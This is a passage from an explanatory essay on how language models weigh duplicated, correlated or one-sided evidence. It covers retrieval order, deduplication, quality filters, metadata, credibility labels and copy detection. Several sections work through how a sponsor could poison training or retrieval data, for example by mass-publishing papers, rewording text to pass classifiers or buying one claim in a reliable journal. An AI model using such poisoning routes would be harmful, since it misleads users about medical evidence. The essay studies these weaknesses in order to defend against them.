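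Separate evidence had a larger effect than repetition or an extra speaker in all five models. This is encouraging after the results with repeated tables, but repetition alone still moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 17 points and GPT-6 Sol by 23 points in the opposite direction. The benchmark results don't show why the directions differed. The effect of independence on a single model also varied by setting. In a different arrangement of the same kinds of evidence, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points, while the sources' records changed them by 94 points.

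Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models use what they knew. When the prompt restated the relevant facts before the question, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Organising the same facts by source added little. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence then raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B still ignored the records but became more sensitive to whether reports shared an origin. Prompts can therefore do more to change how models weigh evidence than the experiments with repeated tables suggested, at least when they state the facts needed to apply the rule.

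The open models in this benchmark answered with their thinking modes off, and the proprietary ones used their providers' normal settings. This may partly explain the differences between models.

### Frontier models that reason first

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (November 2026), Shao, Rezaei and Kamali gave newer models a problem with an exact answer. Two sources each make three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. The reports from one source may be independent, partly dependent or effectively copies. The prompt states all the probabilities, so a program can calculate how confident the model should be.

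The table shows the correct answers when the starting odds are even and the answer in all six reports is yes. A yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. The calculation raises this ratio to the power of n, the number of independent reports that would provide as much evidence as the six.

| Correlation within a source | Value of three agreeing reports | Correct probability | Probability if each source counts once |
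|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 98% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 83% | 78% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 78% | 78% |

The earlier formula for the effective number of studies, which assumes normally distributed errors, gives slightly higher values at the two intermediate correlations (1.88 and 1.36).

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned at a low effort setting before answering, almost exactly matched the correct values of 1.70 and 1.27 for three agreeing reports. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model with thinking disabled, treated the three reports as worth 2.64 and 2.18, and as worth 2.9 even when they were effectively copies. GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off, gave the reports too little weight and stayed close to the starting probability. The stronger models differed from the weaker ones in more than reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much reasoning contributed.

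The researchers also told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers went from almost perfect to typically wrong by about 21 percentage points. The instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies and hurt it when they were independent. Such a rule would suit 40 papers based on one dataset, but it would discard useful evidence if one laboratory had run several separate trials.

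Shao and colleagues show that frontier models can account for shared origins when the prompt describes them. The experiment did not test whether models can find shared origins in real papers.

### The weight behind an answer

A correct answer can still rest on the wrong amount of evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 should both expect heads half the time. If they initially considered every bias equally likely, the probability they assign to heads after *k* heads in *n* tosses is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Another head raises it to 60% for the first person but only 51% for the second.

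Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this difference to measure how much evidence a model's answer was worth. They gave nine open-weight models (8 to 397 billion parameters) either a list of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the totals. Then they added new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved.

The list and the summary contain the same evidence, so models should count each as 64 tosses. But they counted the list as 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as 9 to 151, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Larger models were no more accurate. Suppose half of the original tosses were heads, and only four of 16 new tosses are heads. A model's estimate of the chance of heads should fall from 50% to 45%. It would fall to 34% if the model counted the summary as nine tosses, and to 48% if it counted the summary as 151.

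Research assistants often summarise papers before answering from them. A summary of the 40 weak papers might lead the model to the same initial answer as the full papers, but make it much more or less likely to change that answer after reading the sound trials. The coin experiments did not test this with real studies, but they show that comparing initial answers would not reveal the difference.

Reasoning largely fixed the problem for coin tosses. Three of the open models wrote out the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the result. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67, whether they were listed or summarized. Among proprietary models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both the list and the summary a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. The reasoning models also followed their written totals when they had miscounted.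 In the supplement example, a model that wrote "40 studies for, 3 against" could do the rest of the calculation correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Matching systematic reviews

Real trials also require judgements about quality. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, along with the studies that the reviewers had used. The models had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether the data were insufficient.

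The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60%. Models did worse when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain, and worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", because they usually gave a definite answer. Asking models to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence did not remove this pattern. Reasoning models did not consistently do better, and medical fine-tuning usually made models worse.

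DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards weak studies. That is one reasonable interpretation, but a review can correctly reach a conclusion that none of its trials reached alone. Suppose three trials each find a fall in blood pressure of 3 mmHg with a standard error of 2. Each trial's 95% confidence interval includes zero, but the pooled interval runs from −5.3 to −0.7. A model that failed to pool them would get the answer wrong without having trusted a bad study.

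The measure of agreement has another weakness. The researchers had DeepSeek V3 read each study alone and counted the study as agreeing with the review if the model gave the same answer as the review. A study the model misread could therefore count as disagreeing, and the model would probably misread it again in the main test.

Direct comparisons of quality ratings avoid some of these problems. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which humans and language models agreed on the overall risk of bias for 61% of studies. That figure and the Cochrane comparison come from models that are now old. The coin and report experiments suggest that current models would combine results more accurately, but they included no badly designed trials for a model to discount.

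### One-sided documents

A model can weigh only the documents it receives. If a search engine picked five of the 43 papers on the supplement at random, it would miss all three sound trials about 68% of the time, since (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36)/(43 × 42 × 41 × 40 × 39) = 0.68. The model would then have no contrary result to consider, even if it read the five papers perfectly.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested one-sided retrieval on 210 controversial questions with no settled answer. They added documents that argued for only one side to a searchable collection. On average, these made up 19% of the pro-and-con documents on each topic. Two reviewers checked a sample to confirm that the claims had support in their sources. The researchers scored each answer +1 if it supported a proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral.

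| What the system did | Average score with added supporting documents | Average score with added opposing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Used the top five search results | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Added a warning about one-sided material | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Selected documents from both sides | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Did both | 0.02 | 0.02 |

These results are for Claude Opus 4.8. Four other models also leaned towards whichever side had the added documents. The warning had a limited effect because it could not add the missing arguments, whereas the balanced selection was meant to include two documents on each side and one neutral document.

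Equal representation suits a question on which reasonable people disagree, but it is a crude rule for a drug or supplement. It would show the model two of the sound trials along with two weak papers, which is much better than leaving the trials out. But it would also show two papers from each side when a fringe claim has two bad papers behind it and hundreds of good ones against it.

The order of documents can matter too. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly without documents. When given a single false passage, the models chose its answer 75% of the time. Adding a correct passage reduced this to 21% on average, but the rate was 38% when the false passage came first and 4% when the correct one did. The models had to give a single letter without reasoning, so the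 difference may be smaller in current chatbots.

Asking several models to vote does not help much if they all read the same documents. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed accepted a rumour more than half the time under majority voting. The rate stayed above half even when a judge model with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The paper suggests that agents passing on a summary should record which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections they added themselves. Later agents could then check whether agreeing reports depend on the same evidence.

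## Weighting sources during training

The developer who trains a chatbot's underlying model can decide in advance how much each document will count, whereas the chatbot has to work with the documents its search returns. Programs have to make most of the developer's decisions, because there is too much text for people to read. The AI company Reflection pretrained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which is equivalent to almost five billion papers of 5,000 tokens each.

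### Weighted counts

A developer can remove a document, remove near-copies of it, repeat it, or scale its training penalty. If a document has a weight of 0.05, the training procedure multiplies its penalty by 0.05, so the document contributes one-twentieth as much to each adjustment of the model.

All of these methods fit into the earlier frequency calculation. Let *F* be the total weight of the papers that assert the false claim, and *T* the total weight of those that deny it. The penalty becomes

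*L*(*p*) = −*F* log *p* − *T* log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = *F*/(*F* + *T*). A removed paper has a weight of 0, an ordinary paper 1, and a paper that appears five times 5.

| What the developer does with the papers on the supplement | *F* | *T* | False claim's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 3 | 93% |
| Removes 38 of the 40 weak papers | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Repeats each sound trial 20 times | 40 | 60 | 40% |
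| Gives each weak paper a weight of 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| The same weight, but the sponsor publishes 80 papers | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| The same weight, but the sponsor publishes 400 papers | 20 | 3 | 87% |

When the sponsor's papers have a 40% share of the training weight, a model that always picks the likeliest continuation gives the right answer. If the sponsor doubles its output, that share rises to 57% and the model gives the wrong answer again. A weight of 0.05 per document multiplies the number of papers a sponsor needs by 20, which is a real obstacle if each paper requires a study but a minor one if a language model writes them. To hold the share at 40%, the developer would have to set the weight at 2/*n*, where *n* is the number of papers from the sponsor. This would cap the combined influence of those papers, so the developer would need to know which papers came from the same sponsor.

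Developers have repeated selected sources in training data for years. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that in 2023 Touvron and colleagues included extra copies of documents from the most reliable sources to make a model more accurate. The builders of The Pile also repeated some sources on purpose. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found 139 million documents in The Pile that fell into 64.6 million groups of identical texts, or about two copies per group.

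### Near-copies

The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a common way to remove repeated text. One program looks for identical passages. Another uses MinHash, which computes a short signature for each document and compares the signatures instead of the full texts. This comparison estimates the *Jaccard similarity* of two documents, which is the number of elements they share divided by the number that occur in either. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the program keeps only one of the documents.

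Suppose the elements are the 246 runs of five consecutive words in a 250-word abstract. Changing one word in the middle breaks five runs, so the two versions share 241 of their 251 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.96, and the program removes one version. Replacing every fifth word breaks every run and reduces the similarity to zero, although a reader would immediately recognise the same abstract.

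Removing near-copies would therefore catch one weak paper posted on ten websites, and perhaps some paper-mill articles that reuse a template, but it would miss 40 papers that describe one dataset in different words. It can even increase the false claim's share. In the earlier example, 400 passages in guidelines and textbooks repeated the result of the sound trials and reduced the false claim's share to 9%. If those passages were all copies of one guideline, removing the copies would leave 40 papers against four and raise the share to 91%.

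*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that documents with many copies in one large web collection were likely to be of higher quality, presumably because people copy what they find useful. It proposes using a measure of quality to decide how often each document appears in the training data. A sponsor could exploit a rule based only on copy count by posting its papers widely. One version of the method is harder to exploit because it ranks each document by the worse of its copy count and its score from a quality classifier.

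### What quality filters measure

A quality classifier is a small program that scores documents by how closely they resemble text that somebody has already judged to be good. *Factuality of Large Language Models* traces the idea to Brown and colleagues, who in 2020 kept only a small part of Common Crawl that resembled high-quality reference text. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 used a similar classifier, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). They sorted their web text into 24 topics, then divided each topic into 20 equal tiers by quality score. This gave them 480 groups, and they could include more of some than others.

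Other classifiers learn from a large language model's ratings. For the dataset FineWeb-Edu, Llama-3-70B rated 410,000 web texts from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational) (Fan, Hashemi et al., 2025, *Beyond URLs*). A much smaller model then learned to predict these ratings and scored the rest of the web text. The dataset includes only documents with a rounded score of at least 3. The smaller model can take in only 512 tokens, roughly the length of an abstract and the start of an introduction. If it scores a paper from its opening, a funding statement at the end has no effect on the score.

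Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether style alone could change the scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average score rose with all three classifiers they tried, from 1.19 to 1.49 for FineWeb-Edu's and from about 1.2 to 1.6 for the other two. With a threshold of 3, between 5% and 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted. The average also rose in each of the 26 subject areas they examined.

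The original ratings are part of the problem. Students who rated 100 documents by the same criteria scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary documents.

A more direct test would be to change "lowers blood pressure" to "has no effect on blood pressure" in an abstract and score both versions. That test was not run, but a classifier that responds to vocabulary and tone would probably give the two similar scores. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that these filters improve models mainly by removing the worst text, because they favour documents unlike most low-quality pages. A fabricated trial with a methods section and confidence intervals is also unlike those pages, so the filters would probably keep it.

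Developers can include accuracy in their criteria for rating documents. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, lists factual reliability and credible sources among its quality criteria. The developers used the resulting scores to filter and weight documents. But a language model rated each document from its text, and the classifier's F1 score of 75% measures how well it reproduced those ratings, not how often the documents were true.

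Paper-mill articles get into scholarly training data. Of the papers in the peS2o collection that Gracia matched to retractions, roughly 2,800 (22%) had notices that cited a paper mill or manipulated peer review. peS2o also contains almost no reference lists (three in a sample of 3,001 papers), so a program would have little data there for finding groups of papers that cite one another.

Filters remove most crude attempts to plant text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested planted web text against filters from the pipeline behind Olmo 3. Only 5.5% of the text survived, after rules on length, symbols and repetition, an English-language check and a quality classifier. If the weak papers survived at that rate and all the sound trials got through, the filters would in effect give the weak papers a weight of 0.055, reducing the false claim's share to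 42%. A sponsor could cancel this by publishing about 18 times as much. The sponsor would probably need far less extra text if it were in the form of journal articles, since most of these rules target broken or repetitive pages.

A filter could instead look for signs of machine writing. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 2024 for 12 words that language models overuse. At least one of them appeared in 15.8% of retracted papers and 8.1% of the others. That difference is too small for a useful filter because so few papers are retracted. Removing every paper with one of these words would discard 262 retracted papers and 245,741 others, or about 940 unretracted papers for each retracted one. Many of their authors will have used a language model only to improve their English.

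Developers may also come to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filtering helps less as training compute grows, although it projects that unfiltered web text may not overtake the tested filters until training uses as many as 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The paper compares models' general performance. More compute would not change which claim about the supplement is more common.

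### Showing the source of each document

A developer can show the model where each paper comes from instead of changing how much the paper counts. The model can then learn separate predictions for the manufacturer's papers and the hospitals' papers.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. The model used the domain to predict the text but did not have to predict the domain. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work on questions without one. Skipping this final stage lowered the average score on ten tests from 55.7 to 50.3. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with both stages scored 56.7 after 160 billion tokens, the same as a model trained without domains on 240 billion.

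Users could also partly control the model's answers by adding a domain to the prompt. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% with no domain, 60.9% with a trivia site's domain and 53.6% with the domain of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average score was still 56.7, so the model did not need to recognise the names. They conclude that the benefit comes from grouping documents. They suggest that the model may learn to favour the more useful groups, or may represent the data in a more organised way without judging its quality. Only learning to favour the more useful groups would help with the supplement.

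A web domain identifies a paper's publisher, which may differ from its origin. The 40 weak papers might be spread over 20 journals, and an archive such as PubMed Central could hold all 43 papers under one address. The model would need a label for each paper's laboratory, dataset or funder.

Fan and colleagues later tested other labels on models with 1.5 billion parameters and found that detailed quality scores helped about as much as full web addresses. With either, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Scores rounded to whole numbers gave no noticeable benefit, and combining addresses with detailed scores gave no lasting advantage. The method has since been used to train Step 3.5 Flash, a large open model, with each document's type, language, subject and source placed before its text (*Step 3.5 Flash*, 2026).

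Training a model with labels can make it worse at handling text without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text with known hidden properties. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring those properties from short prompts, but caught up when the prompts were longer. A question such as "Does this supplement lower blood pressure?" is short and has no label, so the false claim could still get 93%.

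### Models that cite their training data

If a model could name the training document behind an answer, a user or a program could check that document for a retraction or a sponsor. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a 1.1-billion-parameter model to do this. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people, gave each document its own identifier, and continued the model's pretraining on them. They then used half of the documents to fine-tune the model to answer questions and cite an identifier, and tested it on the other half.

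When the identifier appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model mostly failed to cite documents it had not practised on. Khalifa and colleagues think it had connected the identifier with the whole document and not with the separate facts. With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly, and its first citation was right for 47.3% of those, so it got both right for about 42% of questions. This version required about 80% more training text. Another version needed less training text because it kept a single identifier at the end, but had the model recite the rest of the document before citing it.

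Each fact in the experiment appeared in exactly one original document, so the results can't show which of 40 papers a model would cite. Even with a perfect citation, a false answer would remain until somebody checked it. To save money, Khalifa and colleagues suggest adding identifiers only to sources developers know are reliable, but this would leave out the papers that most need checking.

### Credibility labels

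Developers can also train a model to use credibility labels that will accompany retrieved documents. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, found that models of the time made poor use of notes marking a document's credibility as high or low. They assembled about 15,000 training examples with documents labelled high, medium or low. They had GPT-3.5 write an explanation of each correct answer that referred to the labels, then fine-tuned several models to produce such explanations.

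One of their tests had 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, with four options each. The models read real articles, labelled as coming from a reliable source, and fake ones that language models had written to support a wrong option. The table shows the share of correct answers for versions of Mistral 7B.

| Version | Half the articles fake | Two-thirds fake | Three-quarters fake |
|---|---|---|---|
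| No labels | 39% | 28% | 20% |
| Labels, no special training | 52% | 40% | 32% |
| Labels and special training | 68% | 64% | 61% |

Without labels, the model did worse than random guessing when three-quarters of the articles were fake. With labels and training, additional fake articles reduced its accuracy much less. The training labels measured only how relevant a document was to the question, so the model had learned to follow labels in general and could do the same with labels for reliability.

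Dropping the low-credibility documents worked badly. At the highest level of fakes, the ordinary model answered 22% of questions correctly. The labels combined relevance with reliability, so this rule could also discard real articles that scored low on relevance. Better labels would help more. On three other question sets, perfect labels raised one trained model's score by an average of 14 percentage points.

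Someone still has to supply the labels. Pan and colleagues knew which news articles were fake because they had commissioned them. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates credibility automatically, assuming that credible documents tend to agree with one another. That assumption is reasonable when different documents make different errors. But among the 43 papers on the supplement, each weak paper agrees with 39 of the other 42 (93%) and each sound trial agrees with two (5%), so the method would probably give the weak papers the highest ratings.

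A language model could also provide the ratings. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed how trustworthy each retrieved document was before answering questions about common misconceptions. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Learning which sources are accurate

A model might not need labels from a developer if it could learn from its training data which sources are usually right. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that this can happen.

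The experiment used 4,000 famous people, most of whom were given meaningless aliases. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, and the tag was a random string that stood for a source. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is Cleopatra's alias. Separate training examples contained questions about the alias, such as what xyz did, with the answer "queen".

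In the first stage of fine-tuning, one tag always marked accurate definitions. If a definition with that tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Another tag always marked wrong definitions, so the answers about an alias identified as Socrates were never true of Socrates. Definitions and questions were in separate examples, so the model, which had 2.8 billion parameters, had to connect them by itself.

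The second stage contained no questions, only definitions of new aliases, some marked with each tag. The model could therefore reduce its training penalty equally well whether or not it treated the tags differently. Afterwards, it still answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions carried the accurate tag. The difference was small for questions like those in the first stage and larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. They repeated the experiment 20 times with new random tags, so the wording of the tags cannot explain the result.

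The effect also appeared in other model families, including Llama 2, and became noticeable at about one billion parameters. It was absent or much weaker when the name did not come last in the definition. Larger batches, which average more examples into each adjustment, also weakened it but made the models worse overall. The effect also appeared in a small text model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, and in an image classifier.

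The researchers don't know why it happens. One possibility is that the first stage changes the model so that learning a definition from the accurate tag also improves its answers to questions about that alias. Measurements of the adjustments partly support this. In the main experiment, a probe of the model's internal activity could not identify which tag had defined an alias, so the model was probably not retrieving a source's reputation each time it answered. If the same is true of real papers, a model might be unable to revise what it learned from a journal after receiving evidence that the journal was corrupt.

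On the direct questions, the model learned definitions with a completely new tag better than those with the accurate tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two stages. If models sometimes favor new sources in this way, a sponsor could benefit by starting a journal or research group with no record.

"Accurate" in these experiments means only that a source helped the model predict the rest of its training data. For the 4,000 people, the question-and-answer examples established the correct answers. If 40 of 43 papers on an obscure supplement are false, there are no comparable examples, and a hospital whose trials contradict most of the literature might look like the inaccurate source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of this risk, citing conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as widespread material that could make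 a false source seem consistent.

### An accurate source with one purchased claim

A sponsor would do better to place one false paper in a journal that is almost always right than to rely on a journal that is usually wrong.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues came close to testing this when they made the tags imperfectly reliable. The better tag was right for a fraction α of the aliases it defined, and the worse tag was wrong for the same fraction. At α = 0.5, the tags carried no information, and the model ignored them. As α rose, the model relied on them more. At α = 0.95, it relied on the tags so heavily that it accepted the better tag's false definitions more readily than the worse tag's true ones, even though its training data included answers that contradicted the false definitions.

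A reader who applied Bayes' rule to the journal's average record would make the same mistake. Suppose a journal is right about 999 of every 1,000 claims, and the exception is the paper the sponsor bought. That record would give the journal's report that the supplement works a likelihood ratio of 999. The three sound trials have a combined ratio of 1/64, so a reader who started at even odds would end at about 16 to 1, or 94% confident that the supplement works. But the journal would have published the purchased paper whether or not the claim was true, so the report's actual ratio is 1, and the probability that the supplement works is about 1.5%.

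The errors in the experiment were distributed randomly across the aliases, so the model could not predict which of the better tag's definitions were false. Purchased claims are more predictable because they concern the sponsor's own products. A model could in principle learn that a journal is generally reliable except on papers that a manufacturer paid for. Similarly, industry affiliation predicted the conclusions of the passive-smoking reviews, while their quality did not. The model would need many examples of sponsored papers that later evidence contradicted, each labeled with its funding source, but authors do not always disclose their funding.

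## Counting studies by origin when a model answers

If each paper has a fixed weight, a sponsor can gain influence by publishing more. A chatbot that retrieves papers can avoid this if a program first groups papers that share an origin and counts each group once. The 40 weak papers on the supplement then count as one and the three sound trials as three, so the false claim's share of the total weight is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. It stays at 25% even if the sponsor publishes 400 papers from the same dataset. A group can also count for less than one. If the weak dataset had half the weight of a sound trial, the share would be 0.5/3.5, or 14%.

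These shares count origins and are not probabilities that the supplement works. The earlier Bayesian calculation, which also counted the 40 papers once, put that probability at about 6%.

Everything depends on grouping the papers correctly:

| What the program does | Contributions for the false claim | Contributions against | False claim's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups all the papers correctly | 1 | 3 | 25% |
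| Splits the 40 papers into three groups | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Splits the 40 papers into ten groups | 10 | 3 | 77% |
| Treats all 40 papers as separate | 40 | 3 | 93% |
| Merges the three sound trials | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Printing more papers no longer helps the sponsor, but making one origin look like three is enough for a tie.

### What happens inside a group

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, studied the step between the search and the answer. Their program receives the retrieved texts with labels showing which ones belong together. Within each group, it deletes exact copies and joins the remaining passages into a single record, which it passes to the model.

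The program keeps the remaining passages because two papers on one trial often contain different information, such as the main result and the side effects. It also matters which passages come from the same trial. Suppose four passages from two trials report a fall in blood pressure, no change in blood pressure, the loss of half the patients, and the loss of almost none. The fall is much weaker evidence if it comes from the trial that lost half its patients, and a program that reported only the number of trials would not show whether it did.

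Liu and colleagues tested four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters on 204 disputed claims and questions. They added evidence for one side and measured how much each model's probability shifted towards it. Four different passages from one document, combined in one record, raised the probability by 3 to 30 percentage points more than a single passage did.

They then grouped the evidence incorrectly, keeping its wording and order the same. Splitting four passages from one document into four records raised the probability of the side they supported by 10.3 to 32.7 points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9.1 to 31.8 points. The models therefore responded to the number of records as well as their content. Some of the effect may have come from the extra headings and identifiers that more records require. When both versions had the same number of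 slots and the same length, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points, and four of the 16 were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In an experiment closer to a coordinated literature, Liu and colleagues took 48 pairs of invented products and wrote four texts in different genres that restated one marketing brief. Presenting the texts as four records instead of one raised support for the product by 10 to 27 points in three models, but lowered it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. When the four texts had separate origins, such as a laboratory test and a user panel, the effect of merging them into one record depended heavily on order. In Qwen3-8B, presenting four records instead of one raised support by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order. A program can control exactly what a model reads, but developers still need to measure how each model responds.

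Telling a model which passages were copies worked less well than removing them. A passage that appeared four times shifted the choices of six models by 9 to 52 points. For the four main models, the researchers tried labelling the copies and adding a rule that each source counts once. This clearly reduced the effect by at least five points in only three of eight combinations of model and question set. Deleting the copies removed the effect completely, because it made the prompt identical to the one without copies.

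A model can count a group once and still use more than one of its papers. For the problem with two sources and six reports, Shao and colleagues also compared simple rules with the exact answer. Using only the earliest report from each source gave a typical error of 21 percentage points when the reports were independent and 11 when their correlation was 0.6. Using the majority of each source's three reports reduced these errors to 14 and 3 points. Both rules were exact when the reports were copies. So if several teams have reanalysed one dataset, it is better to combine their results and count the dataset once than to pick one team's paper.

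### Clues to a shared origin

Liu and colleagues supplied the correct groups in their main experiments. For real papers, somebody has to find them.

Trial registration numbers are the most direct clue that papers report the same study. The main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, and a later analysis of that trial both have the number NCT02456740. A separate trial, ARISE, has a different number. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) used such numbers to check which papers belonged together. It notes that Cochrane's handbook for reviewers already calls for linking all reports of one study while keeping the useful information from each. It also mentions Aggregator, a 2020 program that uses PubMed records to group articles likely to report the same registered trial. Registration numbers won't expose someone who registers many trials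 and fabricates the results.

Papers without a number may still share data. *How Much Does Corpus Choice Change Dependency-Distance Estimates?* (2026), a linguistics study, shows how a program can check for this. The program groups two collections of sentences if their shared text makes up at least 5% of the smaller one, or if their sentence identifiers and sizes nearly match. Collections linked by a chain of such overlaps also form one group. The study describes this as a screen, not proof of independence, since collections with no sentences in common can still share the same annotation rules. A similar check on trials would compare patient records, which journals seldom publish, or at least the number, ages and starting blood pressures of the patients.

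Authors, funders, templates and citations can also link studies to a common origin. Studies that share authors may come from one laboratory, and those that share a template may come from one paper mill. A citation can show that a paper has no evidence of its own, as when the Cureus article cited a bixonimania preprint. Funding matters most when publication is selective. The manufacturer that published only its 40 positive trials would have 40 real datasets, and only the funding or a registry would connect them.

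But a shared funder is also the easiest clue to misuse. If a manufacturer pays for five excellent trials at separate hospitals and publishes them all, counting them as one study would discard good evidence. How studies should be grouped also depends on the claim. Liu and colleagues point out that two articles can share a measurement that bears on one claim but have separate evidence for another.

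*Grading the Narrators* (2026) applies strict rules of this kind to AI systems that pass information to one another. Its method comes from the study of hadith, reports about the Prophet Muhammad that Muslim scholars grade by the people who passed them on. A second chain of sources can raise the grade of a weak report only if the two chains share no author, AI model family or earlier source. In two tests, the program raised the grade in all 707 cases where an independent chain confirmed the report, and in none of the eight control cases where the grade should have stayed the same. But the researchers created the weak reports by giving good sources a low grade, so the tests don't show how the method works on sources that are actually bad.

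Text alone can't always reveal the groups, as Bara's proof about identical reports showed. Liu and colleagues give the exact condition for a program to recover the groups from text with certainty, which is that identical texts must always imply identical groups.

Similarity can still be useful evidence of shared origin. In the product experiment, MinHash, which finds near-copies, failed to group the texts from any of the four-text marketing campaigns. A program that compared the sentences' meanings grouped every campaign correctly and kept the independent texts apart. This was an easy test because Liu and colleagues had written the texts from fixed templates. Among real papers, three independent trials of one supplement may also be very similar in meaning, and such a program could wrongly group them.

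### How shared errors reveal copying

Shared errors can be better evidence of copying than overall similarity. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for finding websites that copy from one another. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful sources will often give the same right answer, but they will rarely make the same mistake unless one copied the other or both copied a third.

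Suppose each source is wrong with probability ε, and each question has *n* equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability ε²/*n*. If one source copies a share *c* of its answers from the other, the probability is ε*c* + (1 − *c*)ε²/*n*. Dong and colleagues used ε = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8 for data on books, which gives probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.16. A single shared mistake is about 400 times as likely if one source copies from the other than if they are independent. A shared right answer is only 1.2 times as likely, and a disagreement is 0.2 times as likely.

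A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying when mistakes are common. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources are each right only 20% of the time and there are 50 possible wrong answers. One shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 49.

Agreement that a supplement works is much weaker evidence of a shared origin, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. With *n* = 1 and the same values for ε and *c*, the ratio falls from 400 to 4.2. A program should therefore look for shared mistakes in details that could go wrong in many ways, such as an impossible average or a misprinted dose. The two bixonimania preprints, for example, both wrongly gave the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres. This method would not flag forty real trials that a sponsor selected for publication, because they would contain no copied mistakes.

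We can't recognise a mistake without knowing the right answer, but we need to know who copied to find that answer. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) proposes solving this circular problem by repeated estimation. The program first estimates who copied, then takes a vote in which suspected copies count for less, and uses the winning answers to improve its estimate.

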